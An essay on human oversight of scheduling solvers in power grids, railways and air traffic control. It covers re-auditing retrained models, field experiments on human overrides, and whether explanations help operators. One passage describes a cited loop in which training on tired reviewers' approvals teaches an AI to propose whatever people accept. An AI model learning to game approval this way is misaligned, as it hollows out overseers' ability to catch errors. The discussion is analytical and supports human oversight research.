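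The old practice fails most clearly in change control. PA Consulting could read a list of changes to Western Australia's software and test only the ones that mattered. Retraining can change every number in a model at once, and an auditor couldn't tell from a list of those changes which ones affect the schedule. Each retrained model should count as a new version, even if the code is unchanged.

A full audit of every version may be impossible. Klamkin and colleagues say that some uses need rapid, automatic retraining, and their models took between about half an hour and 70 minutes to train. The operator could instead automatically run each new model on a fixed set of past days before using it, and compare its costs and near-tie choices with the previous version's. If near-ties that used to go to A started going to B, a person should find out why before the new model goes live.

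A learned solver needs a different trigger for re-audit because it can get worse when the grid changes, even if its software stays the same. Ontario reviewed its older software about every two years, which is reasonable when performance changes mostly because somebody changes the software or the rules. For a learned solver, the operator should track how often the hybrid has to use its classical solver, how wide the gaps are, and how often demand falls outside the range used in training. A steady rise in any of these would be a reason to bring the auditors back early. For a policy, the auditors would also have to check whether the simulator still resembles the grid, or they might certify the policy for conditions that no longer exist.

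## Do human overrides make schedules better?

An audit can confirm that a schedule obeys its formulation without revealing that the formulation omits plant A's leaking valve. Those who argue for keeping a person in command assume that dispatchers will know about such problems and respond well. Researchers have tested similar assumptions with retail merchants, warehouse packers, delivery drivers and bus crews. The strongest experiments concern retail stock, so they provide only indirect evidence about power grids and railways.

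### Two experiments with spare parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of car replacement parts. A data-driven tool identified parts that particular stores should stop carrying, and merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 percent of the stores concerned and let the merchants decide in the rest.

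The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced profits on mature and declining products. The merchants' knowledge may have been worth more for new products because a tool has little sales history to use for them.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate how much to stock. This raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with using the algorithm without their changes.

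According to the paper's web appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the fifth of products with the highest margins produced 97 percent of the net benefit from overrides. Overrides lost money in some low-margin groups. The merchants changed the forecast for about 80 percent of established products, whether the margin was high or low.

Perhaps the results differ because people are better at correcting an input than at replacing an output. Suppose the forecast for the two-plant grid is 94 MW. The solver selects plant B, which is about 3 dollars cheaper at that level. A dispatcher who knows that a factory is running an extra shift can correct the forecast to 100 MW, and the solver will switch to A and save 10 dollars. The dispatcher doesn't have to work out that the choice changes at about 95 MW. But dropping a product and forecasting its sales are different decisions,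 so the two experiments don't prove this explanation.

The appendix also shows why a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Let *e* be the forecast's error and *c* the person's correction, so that the new error is *e* + *c*. Its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is:

var(*e* + *c*) = var(*e*) + var(*c*) + 2 cov(*e*, *c*)

The covariance in the last term is negative when people tend to correct in the right direction. Corrections reduce the scatter only if the last term outweighs var(*c*), the scatter that the corrections add. In the experiment, the corrections added 2,361 to the scatter and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. Merchants who knew just as much but made larger or more erratic changes could have produced a worse forecast than the software's.

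### Packers and delivery drivers

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones, against the advice of an automated ordering system. The pattern suggested that they were allowing for two things the system left out, the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The study was observational, which makes it weaker evidence than an experiment, but it gives a plausible case of people improving on an incomplete formulation.

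Overrides by warehouse workers had more mixed results. At Alibaba's warehouses in China, a classical solver chose which box packers should use. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Some had information the solver lacked and found a better solution. Others couldn't or wouldn't carry out a complicated packing plan and took a larger box. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

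The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages would cause problems, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to Northwestern University's summary. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. For the targeted packages, Sun and colleagues report that the share in which workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Because workers could still override the software, the experiment can't show how much the useful overrides helped. But it does show that a plan people can carry out may work better than one that is better in theory.

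Delivery drivers depart from plans much more often. In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips analyzed 55,525 routes of a soft drink company and found that drivers changed the planned order of stops on 75 percent of them. The changed routes were 2.6 percent longer on average, measured in straight lines between stops (12.1 percent in Mexico and 1.7 percent in the United States). They concluded that the changes added no economic value. That may be too strong, because a driver who goes a little further to arrive when a shop can accept the delivery may save a second trip.

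Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, report a much larger gap for couriers in Shanghai. Using data on 1.4 million deliveries, they predicted travel times with machine learning and calculated the fastest route with a classical method. At the median, the couriers' routes were predicted to take 54 percent longer than the calculated ones, and only about 6 percent matched or beat them. Couriers seemed to prefer the nearest stop. They chose the calculated next stop 65 percent of the time with two packages left, but less than 30 percent of the time with 14 or more.

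The researchers didn't know what navigation tools these couriers used, so the couriers may never have seen the calculated routes. The study compares people with a solver, and doesn't measure what happens when people overrule one. The benchmark was also rough, since the median route took 51 percent longer than predicted. Still, if the couriers had been avoiding traffic that the model didn't account for, the routes that looked worst in the model should have been faster than predicted, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such pattern.

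### Buses in Chicago and trains in Germany

The closest test of a learned solver in live dispatching was on two bus routes in Chicago. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, trained a neural network in a simulator to recommend how long a bus should wait before leaving, so that buses arrived at more regular intervals. Supervisors passed the instructions to drivers and recorded them in an app.

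| | Route 81, one week in 2022 | Route 66, two weeks in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions recorded | 80 | 174 |
| Share that drivers followed | 35% | 57% |
| Change in passengers' average wait | Down 8.7% (morning), 19.9% (afternoon) | Down 5.8% |

Waits fell even though drivers ignored many of the instructions. But each pilot was compared with the two weeks before it, and the transit agency assigned extra supervisors to the routes. Route 81 also had 6 percent more afternoon trips during the pilot. The solver probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

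The drivers seem to have deviated from instructions more out of habit than special knowledge. On Route 81, they were less likely to follow an instruction the further it was from the timetable, and those who were told to leave three to five minutes early but didn't comply all left closer to the scheduled time. The agency had long emphasized punctuality, so drivers were following one of its goals at the expense of another. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite a 2015 simulation in which buses kept 88 percent of the possible benefit when every driver had a 50 percent chance of complying. The benefit fell substantially when particular buses never complied, so an average compliance rate can hide a serious problem.

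German railway dispatchers choose more directly whether to follow a recommendation. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes software that recommends changes to the order and tracks of trains. It uses a classical solver with some learned hints, has 60 seconds to find a schedule, and makes recommendations only if the optimality gap is 10 percent or less. A dispatcher who likes a recommendation then has to telephone the signal setter, who controls the signals and switches in that area.

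As a result, dispatchers often don't carry out recommendations at the most stressful times, when there are many conflicts between trains. A log would record this as a rejection, although the dispatcher may have agreed and had no time to call. The company plans to put the recommendations into the main control system, where the dispatcher and signal setter could each accept or reject them with a click. Zieger and Richta don't report acceptance rates or compare delays when dispatchers did and didn't follow the advice, which is the evidence we would most like to have.

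### When the person knows more

Overrides seem to help when the person knows a relevant fact that the software lacks and keeps the change in proportion to it. Overrides for the growing products in the first spare parts experiment fit this description, as do those by the supermarket managers who allowed for handling work. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short research summary, similarly reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding selectively when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

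Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. A planner may raise a forecast out of optimism or fear of running out of stock, but probably needs a specific reason to cut one sharply.

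Operators can be confident in an override that makes the schedule worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in the United States, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges often wait months to learn how a decision turned out, if they ever do, whereas a dispatcher may see an overloaded line within minutes. But a dispatcher who keeps an extra plant running every evening "to be safe" gets no such feedback, because nothing visibly goes wrong and the cost is spread over thousands of customers.

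### Using override records to improve the software

A company can treat each override as a report that something may be missing from the solver. The right repair depends on the reason:

| What the record shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher knew about a leaking valve | The data, by adding equipment reports |
| Planners keep moving work away from busy days | The formulation, by adding the cost of handling that work |
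| Demand is higher than forecast every holiday | The forecasting model, by retraining it |
| The dispatcher agreed but had no time to call | The procedure or the control room display |
| No reason, and the result cost more | Nothing in the software, until someone has talked to the dispatcher |

Training a system on people's corrections can work better than leaving them to make the same correction every day. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that learned from the supermarket managers' changes and outperformed the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same amount of stock. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a related method, Human-Guided Learning, in which people's judgments help train the forecasting model. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than established methods such as letting people adjust the model's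 forecasts afterwards.

The same process can also train a model to repeat bad choices. Suppose dispatchers replace plant A with plant B for two weeks because of the valve, and the log contains only the final schedules. A model trained on that log could learn that B is the better choice at 100 MW and keep choosing it after the repair, at a cost of 10 dollars an hour. A model trained to imitate Shanghai's couriers might likewise learn to choose the nearest stop.

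Approvals can be as misleading as overrides when used as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which tired people approve proposals without studying them, the developer treats the approvals as success, and training rewards proposals that are easy to approve. The paper is about agents built on language models, but a solver trained on dispatchers' clicks could similarly learn to propose whatever they usually accept. It would then have a high acceptance rate but give dispatchers little useful advice.

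It is also hard to tell from a log whether an override was right, because only one of the two schedules ran. An analyst can calculate what the solver's proposal would have cost according to the formulation. But if the dispatcher acted on something outside the formulation, that calculation will make a good override look like a waste of money. In the valve example, B looks 10 dollars too expensive unless the analyst includes the chance that A would have failed. The company should therefore record the reason for each override before anyone knows the result, and test any retrained model on days that weren't in its training data.

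### Bainbridge, Elish and Green

A record of good overrides doesn't guarantee that future ones will be good. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators lose the skill to run a system by hand when a machine normally runs it, yet they must still handle the rare and difficult cases. A dispatcher who has accepted the solver's schedules for five years may struggle to build one during a storm.

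The usual reply is to make people practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the software, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether anyone notices them. They also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the software less often as they get tired. In a control room, the planted errors should probably stay in a simulator, since a missed one could reach the grid. These measures are sensible, but they take staff time that the company may have bought the software to save. Much of the recent evidence that AI weakens people's skills comes from writing and programming, so we don't know how quickly dispatchers would lose theirs.

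Madeleine Clare Elish objected in 2019 that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Suppose a dispatcher has five minutes to accept a plan covering hundreds of batteries, and the plan overloads a line. The log will record that the dispatcher accepted the plan, but not that nobody could have checked it in that time.

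A company can answer this objection by matching a dispatcher's responsibility to what the dispatcher could see and do. The log should record how long the dispatcher had, what was on the screen and which alternatives were available. The company should be responsible for decisions that no one had time to examine. This is fair to the dispatcher, but it weakens one of the original arguments for keeping a person in command, that a regulator would have someone to question.

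Ben Green's 2022 critique is the most damaging of the three for regulators. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight can make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because people assume that someone will catch its mistakes. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

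Defenders of human command can reply that Green was writing about governments, and that many of the best-known failures involve judgments about people, such as bail decisions. Grid dispatchers have specialized training, quick feedback on physical problems and often a second solver to consult. The 4.92 percent gain in the spare parts experiment also shows that people can add value in the right arrangement. But that result supports Green's proposal, because it took an experiment to find that arrangement.

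### What a dispatcher needs in order to be a safeguard

Recent research tries to specify when oversight can work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Here is what each would mean for the dispatcher who hears about the leaking valve:

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the outcome. The dispatcher must be able to start plant B before A fails, so a veto that arrives after the "last time to decide" doesn't count.
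- **Epistemic access** is knowing enough to recognize the risk and deal with it. The dispatcher needs the report about the valve and needs to know whether the solver has already allowed for it.
- **Self-control** means being in a fit state to decide, which a dispatcher at the end of a long night shift may not be.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly. A company that criticizes every 10-dollar override but never an unexamined approval is discouraging this.

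Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study was small and did not involve scheduling, but British engineers who send hundreds of battery instructions with one command have even less time for each.

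People can also oversee a system from outside the control room. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from reviewing many outputs and then retraining or redesigning the system. For example, a planner could review a month of near-ties for a pattern that no single schedule would show. The paper also includes a compliance role for people who enforce rules and contracts.

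Gaube and colleagues also set out three increasingly demanding goals for a human overseer: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. A company should decide which of these it expects from its dispatchers. Taking over requires practice and a working fallback, and catching errors requires time to look for them. To claim that its dispatchers meet the third goal, the company needs to compare their results using the solver with the solver's results alone, which few of the studies above do.

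### Overriding a learned solver

Most of these practices come from software that changed slowly. Limits set in advance probably carry over best to learned optimizers, provided ordinary code enforces them. In Chicago, the system capped the neural network's waiting times and limited how late a bus could run. It also showed supervisors a recommendation from a simple formula, in which a bus waits for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap in front. If the next bus is 10 minutes behind and the last one left 4 minutes ago, the bus waits 3 minutes. The formula is a good fallback because a supervisor can work it out without a computer.

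Correcting an input is less reliable with a solution proxy than with a classical solver. If a dispatcher raises the demand forecast to 160 MW, a classical solver will apply its limits to the new figure. A solution proxy may not respond properly if that figure is outside its training range, so its new schedule needs a feasibility check.

Having a dispatcher approve each decision works poorly when the solver acts every few seconds. A dispatcher's sense of when to distrust a classical solver may also not apply to a learned one. After years with a classical solver, a dispatcher may know that it handles a certain group of plants poorly. Retraining a learned solver can remove an old weakness and create a new one overnight, leaving the dispatcher suspicious of the wrong schedules. If the company already compares each new version with the old one on past days, it should show dispatchers the differences.

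Override logs are still useful, but they need more care, because automatic retraining can build a bad habit into the optimizer without anyone writing it down as a new limit or cost.

### An experiment that would settle more of the question

A grid operator could let dispatchers propose overrides as usual but carry out only a random half of them. This would be safe only when the schedules with and without the override were both feasible and passed the normal reliability checks, and dispatchers could still force an override in an emergency. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a similar design in a field experiment on prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the price changes that people proposed, but only ones that an algorithm expected to do relatively badly.

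In scheduling, one override changes the next decision, which rarely happens in pricing. If the dispatcher starts plant B at six o'clock, B is already running at seven, so using it then incurs no start-up cost. The operator would therefore do better to randomize whole days than single decisions. Dispatchers would approve each schedule on some days, correct only inputs and limits on others, and step in only for emergencies on the rest. The operator should repeat the comparison with a classical solver and a learned solver that follow the same formulation.

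If costs vary from day to day by about 5 percent for reasons the analyst can't explain, detecting a 1 percent difference between two arrangements requires roughly 400 days of each. Several control rooms could split those days between them. A long trial would also help test Bainbridge's objection, which concerns skills that fade over years, too slowly for a two-week pilot to detect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing experiments for people who use an algorithm repeatedly.

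The researchers would still learn little about rare failures from ordinary days. To study those failures, they could put dispatchers in a simulator, make the solver fail without warning, and measure how many noticed, how long they took and whether their own schedule kept the power on. To find out whether dispatchers were losing the ability to take over, they could test the same people before they start using the learned solver and again a year or two later, and compare them with a group that had kept the old one.

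## Do explanations help the people who run the system?

The power to override a schedule is not much use to a dispatcher who can't tell which schedules need overriding. Explanations are meant to help with this, and researchers can now produce many kinds, from shadow prices to probes that read a neural network's plan. However, the operators in the studies below mostly wanted to know what a schedule would do and whether they could rely on it, and seldom asked how a model works. Experiments that gave operators more explanation have not shown much benefit, though few measured whether decisions improved.

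Most of the experiments come from air traffic control. A controller has to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, or 1,000 feet vertically, and may have only a few minutes to change a plane's course. A grid dispatcher's job is fairly similar, since both have to judge a proposal quickly against fixed limits, but the results may not carry over completely.

### What operators ask for

Mussi and colleagues held a workshop with European grid, rail and air traffic operators and found that all of them explore possible actions and then check them. A grid engineer might think of changing a plant's output or rerouting power, then run a simulation to see whether it would relieve an overloaded line. The engineer needs to know which actions are currently available, because some equipment needs time to cool down before anyone can switch it again. They also have to weigh how likely a problem is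 against how much damage it would do.

Operators can't answer any of these questions from a chart of a neural network's activations. GridOptions, the control-room tool, comes closer to giving them what they need. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the decision to them.

Spanish air traffic staff gave more detailed answers after trying two learned solvers in TAPAS, a European research project. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes the trials, from around 2022. The first solver was for flow managers, who work a day ahead and delay flights when part of the airspace would be too crowded. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose the delays. A decision tree trained to imitate the policy then generated reasons for and against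 each flight's delay, and a second screen showed every step of the calculation.

After three days, the managers considered the explanations appropriate but said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step calculation in normal work. They wanted to see the effect on each sector of airspace, with totals, such as the number of flights delayed, that they could trace back to particular flights. They also wanted to know that the solver didn't favor any airline or country. Plant B's owner would have the same concern about favoritism in near-ties, and an explanation of a single decision can't settle it.

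The managers already used CASA, a program that assigns delays automatically. CASA is a black box to them, but they trust it because it works. An airline whose flights CASA delays may care more about the reasons.

British controllers wanted to see what was constraining the software. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and Falcon optimizes the plans of several aircraft together, so neither is a learned solver. The display highlighted the other aircraft that limited what a selected plane could do, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

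The highlighting helped the controllers find a mistake. Hawk had flagged a plane because a faster one was catching up with it, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, which a controller called "basically nothing". The controllers liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found that they had a lot to interpret. Their trust depended on whether the program controlled traffic well, and fell when they saw the same failure twice.

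These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues didn't test whether the display led to better decisions. Still, the idea would be easy to apply to a power grid. If plant B is idle because of a limit on a distant transmission line, the display could highlight that line.

### Dispatchers, planners, auditors and engineers

People with different jobs need different explanations. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues reviewed 48 articles in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) and found two main groups. Developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behavior. Telling users about a system's limits and possible failures can increase their trust in it. Mehmeti and colleagues note that Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also includes the people who govern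 and maintain the system after it goes into use.

A power grid dispatcher probably needs the least detail, because the deadline for a decision may be minutes away. The likely result and the most important limit may be enough. A planner has time to compare several schedules and their trade-offs.

An auditor needs to reproduce a decision months later, so saved inputs and software versions matter more than a clear display. An engineer who has to repair or retrain the model needs to look inside it. Even if dispatchers never see them, the probes and edited activations described earlier could help an engineer find out why a routing solver performs poorly on clustered stops.

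*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that replays how a program dealt with a conflict between aircraft, including the strategy it selected and the changes it made to the plan. According to the paper, this detail is essential for validation and building trust, but an unnecessary burden during routine operations. The Spanish flow managers made much the same distinction, and thought the step-by-step calculation would probably be useful for training and certification.

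*Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) argues that learned software could stabilize a grid's voltage and frequency when people are too slow to react. It also argues that the software's actions have to convince operators and allow a proper investigation of any damage. But in an emergency too fast for operators to react, they don't have time to read an explanation either. The explanation is then mainly for the investigator, and limits set in advance have to protect the operator.

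### Experiments with air traffic controllers

The second TAPAS trial was closer to a dispatcher's work. A learned solver looked 10 minutes ahead for aircraft that would come too close to each other, and proposed changes of course, speed or altitude every 30 seconds. The display listed each conflict, its severity and the possible solutions in order of preference. Valle and colleagues deliberately left out any explanation of the model.

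Working controllers used it for three days on simulated traffic over Spain. They said that they needed only a few of the items on the screen, mainly:

- which aircraft were involved
- how long remained before the conflict
- how close the aircraft would get
- the best solution
- when the diverted aircraft should return to its flight plan.

They preferred to see one solution by default, with others available on request. Even when they disagreed with a proposal, they tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Most said that more information wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding, given how little time they had.

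Valle and colleagues also made the solver malfunction while it was acting automatically, and the controllers noticed and took over in every run. This result is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and these controllers still directed traffic themselves every day. They worried that they would lose the ability to do so if their job became mostly monitoring, which was Bainbridge's objection.

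ARTIMATION, another European project, compared three levels of explanation directly. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students (the abstract reverses the two numbers). The solver was a classical one, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions. Participants watched a conflict develop, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew their own. They saw the proposal in one of three forms:

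- The "black box" showed only the new routes and the instructions for the pilots.
- The heat map added colored areas showing where the solver had found safe and unsafe routes.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of steps, along with an alternative and the last moment at which the controller could act.

All 11 experts said they preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants overall also reported understanding the black-box proposals better than the storyboard ones. On the harder conflicts, the other two displays scored no better than the black box on "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", with an average rating of 3.44 out of 5 for all three displays.

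The details in the heat map and storyboard were mostly relevant. The storyboard showed what else was possible and how long operators could wait, which are both things that operators ask about. The heat map let them allow for things the solver might not know about, such as turbulence, much as a dispatcher might need to allow for plant A's leaking valve. But the heat map could hide information on the radar screen, and the storyboard took time to study, so even a useful explanation can fail because it interferes with the operator's work.

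The students were more open to the extra detail, though six of the 10 still preferred the black box. Three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants saw potential for all three in training, but two warned that trainees who used such tools too early might copy the software before developing their own approach.

### When the explanation reveals a disagreement

The largest of these experiments, part of the European project MAHALO, tested whether advice should come with more explanation or match the controller's own style. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed results from 32 of them (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

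The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they returned for 18 short runs in which software proposed a new heading for one of two aircraft on a collision course. The experiment varied two things:

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | The controller's own past choices | The whole group's past choices | A solver that ignored controllers' preferences |
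| Explanation | A line showing the new heading | The line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings | The line, the diagram and a written reason |

A neural network produced the group advice, and reinforcement learning tuned the solver that ignored preferences. The researchers had too little data to train a separate network for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's choices.

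More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favorably when they had more explanation.

Westin and colleagues offer a good reason for this. The fuller explanations showed the solver's target distance between aircraft, so controllers could compare it with their own usual margin. In one Italian scenario, the target was 7.7 nautical miles. With the full explanation, the half of the controllers whose usual margins were closest to that figure typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

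Lower acceptance can therefore mean that an explanation worked. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary from the European Union's CORDIS research database, describes a hypothetical case in which a solver gives poor advice and a good explanation should make controllers accept the advice less often.

MAHALO couldn't show whether this happened. The solver aimed for at least 6.6 nautical miles of separation in every scenario, well above the required 5, so many of the disagreements were probably about preference. None of the measures recorded whether a controller's change improved the advice.

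Matching advice to a controller's style had mixed effects. An earlier experiment showed 16 controllers replays of their own solutions, disguised as advice from software, and they accepted these more often and responded faster. In MAHALO, the Swedish controllers generally responded well to personalized advice. In one Italian scenario, however, controllers agreed more with the solver that ignored their preferences. One possible reason is that many controllers were not very consistent, and the researchers had only six examples of how each one handled a given conflict.

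I am wary of scheduling software that fully copies a dispatcher's style. It could be more popular but preserve a bad habit, like the Chicago bus drivers' attachment to the timetable. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, especially the separation distance, within a system that still optimizes. A grid dispatcher could choose how much spare capacity to keep, and the log would record the choice.

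### Little evidence from grids and railways

Outside aviation, the evidence is much weaker. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested recommendations from reinforcement learning in a simulated control room. Participants who found the AI easier to understand also had a better grasp of what was happening in the plant. But this is only a correlation, and people who follow events closely may find any explanation easier to understand. Participants also tended to see the AI as extra work.

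For power grids, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. They recorded how long the operator took, how extensive the operator's changes were, how far the grid remained outside its limits, and the operator's trust and heart rate. These measures make the study a useful template for an experiment, but it had only one pilot participant, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the recommendations help.

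The AI4REALNET project may eventually provide better evidence. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns. By September 2025, the project had defined 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators and planned to measure operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's progress report, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The report gives no results from operators.

### Do explanations make people rely on AI too much?

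There is far more evidence from simpler tasks, such as classifying images or predicting house prices. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It drew 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. Adding explanations didn't change the overall result.

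One objection is that the participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which participants were told the right answer after each decision.

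This feedback seems to matter a lot when people also get explanations. Berger and colleagues measured how much better or worse the combination was than the better of the person and the AI, in standard deviations:

| | Result | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The evidence that unverified explanations are associated with worse performance is fairly strong. The evidence for a benefit with feedback is weaker, because it comes from only 24 results and the interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

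As with overrides, a dispatcher may never learn that a choice cost 10 dollars too much. The company could give dispatchers this feedback by calculating afterwards what the rejected schedules would have cost and discussing the results with them every week. Dispatchers could also use these results to learn which explanations to believe.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI advice with and without explanations. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) People did better with explained advice than with no help, but the explanation itself added little. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Haag's analysis covers only tasks in which people choose between fixed options, which leaves out much of what a planner does.

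The main danger is that an explanation makes bad advice more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones, although participants working with the AI still did better than the AI alone.

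Both can be true. Suppose a solver proposes 100 schedules, 90 good and 10 bad. Rejecting a good one wastes $10, while accepting a bad one causes an outage that costs $1,000.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good schedules accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Bad schedules accepted | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 90 |
| Cost of mistakes | 4,100 dollars | 8,020 dollars |

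The explanations improve the dispatcher's accuracy but almost double the cost of mistakes, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only acceptance or accuracy.

### How researchers evaluate explanations

Many papers on explanations include no tests with people. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, wrote that their air traffic control charts bridge the gap "between black-box AI systems and human understanding", but no controller looked at the charts. Their simulator has only one aircraft, on a flat grid 40 nautical miles across. They illustrated the charts with one sample flight and left validation in more realistic traffic to future work.

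Such a simple simulator is somewhat unusual, since TAPAS used real traffic data and working controllers years earlier, but the lack of users is more typical. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent papers on decision support in control rooms. Only 11 assessed the system from the users' point of view, and only three of those also involved users in the design. Seven of the 25 dealt with explainability, and of those, one concerned railways and none concerned electric power.

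User studies exist for some explanation tools. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024), written with support from Germany's rail research center, reviewed 68 user studies on saliency maps alone. Studies of the internals of routing and puzzle solvers tested whether an explanation was faithful, not whether it would help a planner.

When researchers do involve operators, they often ask whether the operators like an explanation or feel they understand it. Their answers can help designers improve a display, but operators can feel they understand a bad schedule. A better experiment would mix good and bad proposals, set a realistic time limit and measure how often operators accept each kind. It would compare operators working with no solver, with a solver and with a solver that explains itself, and it would run long enough for them to learn from the results.

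### Which tool answers which question

The table matches the tools to what people in each job need. "Argued" means researchers have proposed the tool for this purpose, but none of the studies above tested it with operators.

| Question | Who needs the answer most | Possible tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will this schedule do? | Dispatchers and planners | Simulations and "what if" runs | Operators found them useful in trials; effect on decisions not measured |
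| Which limit is driving it? | Dispatchers | Highlighting, conflict sets, shadow prices | Highlighting helped in a small trial with classical solvers; the rest argued |
| What else is possible? | Planners | Alternative schedules, counterfactuals | Mixed for alternatives, which controllers wanted only on request; counterfactuals argued |
| How sure is the solver, and when will it fail? | Dispatchers | Lower bounds, confidence estimates, failure warnings | Unmet |
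| Does it favor anyone? | Planners and auditors | Comparisons across many past schedules | Unmet |
| Can we reconstruct the decision? | Auditors | Saved inputs and versions, replay tools | Saved inputs worked in audits of classical solvers; replay argued |
| How did the model reach its answer? | Engineers | Imitation trees, saliency maps, probes | Flow managers accepted a tree but didn't want the detail in daily work; the rest argued |

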